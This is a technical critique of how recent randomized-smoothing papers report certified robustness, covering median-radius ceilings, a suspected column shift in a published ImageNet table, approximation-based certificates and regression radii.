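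A classifier that gives every connection the same label would have the same medians as Qwen3 on HIKARI. Li takes the median over all connections on which the classifier did not abstain, so wrong labels count as much as right ones. Certified accuracy shows the difference between the two classifiers. The HIKARI test sample has 40 connections from each of three classes, so a constant classifier scores 33.3% at any radius up to the ceiling, while Qwen3 scores 100% at 0.25.

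One of Li's experiments may have produced such a classifier. Li trained LLaMA3 on one dataset and tested it on the other, using three classes. In both directions, accuracy and certified accuracy were 33.3%, and the model never abstained. These results are what one would expect from a model that gives nearly every connection the same label. Li describes them as chance-level performance, but a model that picked a class at random for each noisy copy would spread its predictions over the classes and abstain on nearly every input. If the model did give nearly every connection the same label, its median radius was also at or near the ceiling.

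Li mentions the ceiling but puts it at about 0.453 for σ = 0.25, which is slightly too low because the reported median is 0.456. In the same paragraph, Li takes medians of 0.34 to 0.46 as proof of "genuine margin" above a radius of 0.05. This is correct in that the certificates are valid and half of the radii are at least as large as the median. But the median is a poor measure of how much margin a model has, and on HIKARI it grows with σ without the model improving.

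A larger sampling budget would raise the HIKARI median without any change to the model. With N = 1,000, the ceiling at σ = 0.25 is 0.616, up to 35% higher than the current median. Li reran the certification with N = 1,000 and found that certified accuracy at r = 0.05 rose by at most 4.1 points, which Li takes as evidence that 200 copies are nearly enough. That may be true for certified accuracy at such a small radius, but it isn't true for the median.

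The main security result doesn't depend on the median. Li starts from an attacker who can change each controllable feature by at most 0.05 on the scaled inputs. HIKARI has 25 such features, so the total L2 change is at most 0.05 × √25 = 0.25. Deriving the radius from the attacker's limits is a good way to choose it. At 0.25, Qwen3 has a certified accuracy of 100% and LLaMA3 has 65.0%, even though both have a median of 0.456.

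The 100% comes from 120 connections, so the 95% interval is about 97% to 100%. Li used one training run for each model and warns against reading much into differences below 4 or 5 points. The classes are equal in size, but real traffic may be mostly normal, so an overall score could hide missed attacks. A deployment would need results for each class.

### Why a median doesn't cure the fault

If more than half of the inputs share the highest possible certified radius, the median equals that maximum. A median is usually safer than a mean when a few extreme values distort the mean, but with certified radii, many inputs can reach the maximum.

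The median can hide failures that the average shows. If ten inputs each have a radius of 0.456, the mean and median are both 0.456. If the classifier then fails on four of them, and these count as zero, the mean falls to 0.274 but the median stays the same.

If failures count as zero, the median certified radius is the radius at which the certified accuracy curve crosses 50%. It therefore depends on only one point of the curve, and many models' curves never reach 50%. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, six of the seven methods that Sun and colleagues compare have less than 50% certified accuracy at r = 0, so their medians are all zero. The seventh, Gaussian training, has 51.5% certified accuracy at r = 0 and a median of about 0.05. It would rank first by median, although CAT-RS certifies three times as many images at r = 2.0.

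Leaving out abstentions avoids the zeros, but the median can then rise when a model abstains on more of its difficult inputs. On a third dataset, RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 abstained on 78% of the connections with Li's default training, so the reported median of 0.045 describes only the other 22%.

When a median is at the ceiling, it would be clearer to report the share of inputs that reached the ceiling and the certified accuracy at the radius that matters.

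### Errors that a printed table can reveal

The ceiling on the certified radius also helps check other kinds of tables. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports certified accuracies for HyCAS, a network that adds random noise internally as well as to the input. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, HyCAS certifies 22.9% of images at r = 1.5. With the usual formula and α = 0.001, that radius would require about 7 billion noisy copies per image.

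The figure may still be correct, because Dhar and colleagues also prove a second kind of certificate that doesn't have the same ceiling. It uses the gap between the network's two highest average outputs and a limit on how fast those outputs can change. But the table should show which certificate each entry comes from, especially since three of the earlier smoothing methods in it also have entries above the usual ceiling.

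The ImageNet baseline in the same table has a more serious problem. At σ = 0.5, ordinary randomized smoothing falls from 28.7% at r = 0.75 to zero at r = 1.0, although the ceiling with 100,000 copies is about 1.9. A budget of 100 to 300 copies could explain the drop. On CIFAR-10, however, the same method at the same σ still certifies 9.3% at r = 1.5, which takes at least 5,000 copies. Comparing the row with the ImageNet results of Sun and colleagues suggests another explanation:

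| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline in Dhar and colleagues | 57.3% | 45.9% | 36.8% | 28.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian training in Sun and colleagues | 57.2% | – | 45.8% | – | 37.2% | 28.6% |
| HyCAS | 69.2% | 60.6% | 53.9% | 45.6% | 41.1% | 32.7% |

(Here a dash marks a radius that the source doesn't list.) The baseline's values for 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seem to be in the columns for 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The row for σ = 0.25 shows the same shift. If so, HyCAS leads the baseline by 8 points instead of 17 at r = 0.5, and by 4 points instead of 41 at r = 1.0.

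N can also mean different things in different rows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* proposes LBS, a method that runs the network only once per image. LBS approximates the network's response to small noise with a linear function, derives a distribution over the class probabilities, and draws N samples from that distribution. In the main comparison every method has N = 100,000, but for LBS this is the number of samples from the derived distribution, while for ordinary smoothing it is the number of noisy images the network classified.

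The CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5 show why this matters:

| Method | Training with noise | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | no | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary smoothing | yes | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| LBS | no | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

At σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.0 requires a p_A of at least 0.977. If the LBS radii were valid for the usual smoothed classifier, then for 75.2% of the images the network would have to label at least 97.7% of noisy copies correctly. When ordinary smoothing tests this directly on a network trained without noise, the correct label gets a clear majority for only 8.4% of the images. The two rows therefore can't both describe the smoothed classifier of the same kind of network.

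The confidence bound in LBS covers the sampling error but not the approximation error. The paper bounds part of the approximation error by assuming that noise changes the network's outputs only a little. That is hard to believe at σ = 0.5 for a network that performs so badly under ordinary noise. So the LBS figures aren't certificates in the same sense as the others and don't belong in the same ranking, although the method is about 14 times faster.

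### Reporting practice in 2025 and 2026

The four papers above, *RRISE* and a paper on regression date from 2025 and 2026, and six papers are too few to show how common any practice is. The five that certify classifiers use certified accuracy as their main measure, and none bases its main claim on an average radius over the whole test set. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still reports average radii, though.

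*Dual Randomized Smoothing* comes closest to what the critique recommends. Its main tables give certified accuracy at each radius, without an average, and have a separate row for each fixed σ. It cites the critique as a proposal for new metrics. But three of the critique's four authors also wrote this paper, so it isn't evidence that the critique has changed anyone else's practice. Neither Li nor *RRISE* cites the critique.

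The distribution of p_A, the critique's main proposal, is less suited to a system that chooses σ for each image, because the same p_A then gives different radii on different images. Li used part of the distribution to diagnose the failure on RT-IoT2022. With two noisy copies of each training example, 78.0% of connections had an estimated p_A of at most 0.5, so the model rarely gave a stable answer under noise. A median over the remaining connections can't show this. With four copies, only 12.5% of connections led to an abstention, 76.2% had a p_A above 0.8, and certified accuracy at r = 0.05 rose from 4% to 76%.

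*RRISE* pays special attention to inputs near the boundary of certification. It trains a second network to predict p_A from the clean image, so that certification takes a single run of that network. Its results include the share of inputs whose lower bound on p_A is between 0.5 and 0.75, averaged over three training seeds. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, this share caught a problem that certified accuracy at r = 0 had missed:

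| Method | Certified accuracy at r = 0 | Share with a bound between 0.5 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, N = 10,000 | 70.9% | 17.0% |
| *RRISE* | 70.3% | 16.1% |
| Earlier learned predictor | 72.8% | 67.6% |

The earlier predictor has the highest certified accuracy at r = 0, but two thirds of its inputs are barely certified. A bound of 0.75 gives a radius of 0.17, so at most 32.4% of its inputs can have a larger radius. For *RRISE*, at least 54.2% of inputs do, because 70.3% are correct and certified and at most 16.1% of all inputs are in the near-boundary group. A full certified accuracy curve would show the earlier predictor's weakness as a steep drop just after r = 0.

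The average radius within this group is much less useful. On CIFAR-10, *RRISE* and ordinary sampling both average 0.08 to two decimals, but every radius in the group is between 0 and 0.17, so any two methods are likely to have similar averages. Also, each method defines the group by its own estimates, so the groups contain different images.

The main comparison in *RRISE* uses a failure probability of 0.25 instead of the usual 0.001. This is fair to the sampling methods, which also use 0.25, but the figures aren't comparable with results from papers that use 0.001. At N = 10,000, this change alone raises the ceiling on the certified radius from 3.2σ to 3.6σ.

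Regression needs further information. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, certify models that predict a number, such as the angle of a rotated digit. The certificate guarantees that the smoothed prediction moves by at most a chosen tolerance ε. In the simplest version, the radius is

R = σ√(ln(1 + ε²/C)),

where C bounds the variance of the base model's output under noise. If C equals ε², the radius is 0.83σ. Doubling the tolerance raises it to 1.27σ with the same model, so a table of regression radii means little unless it states ε.

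The constant predictor is an even bigger problem here than in classification. A model that returns the same angle for every image has zero output variance, and the radius given by the formula grows without limit as C approaches zero. Classification papers can count the radius of a wrong label as zero, but this certificate has no such rule because it concerns only how far the prediction moves. A regression paper therefore has to report the prediction error next to any summary of the radii.
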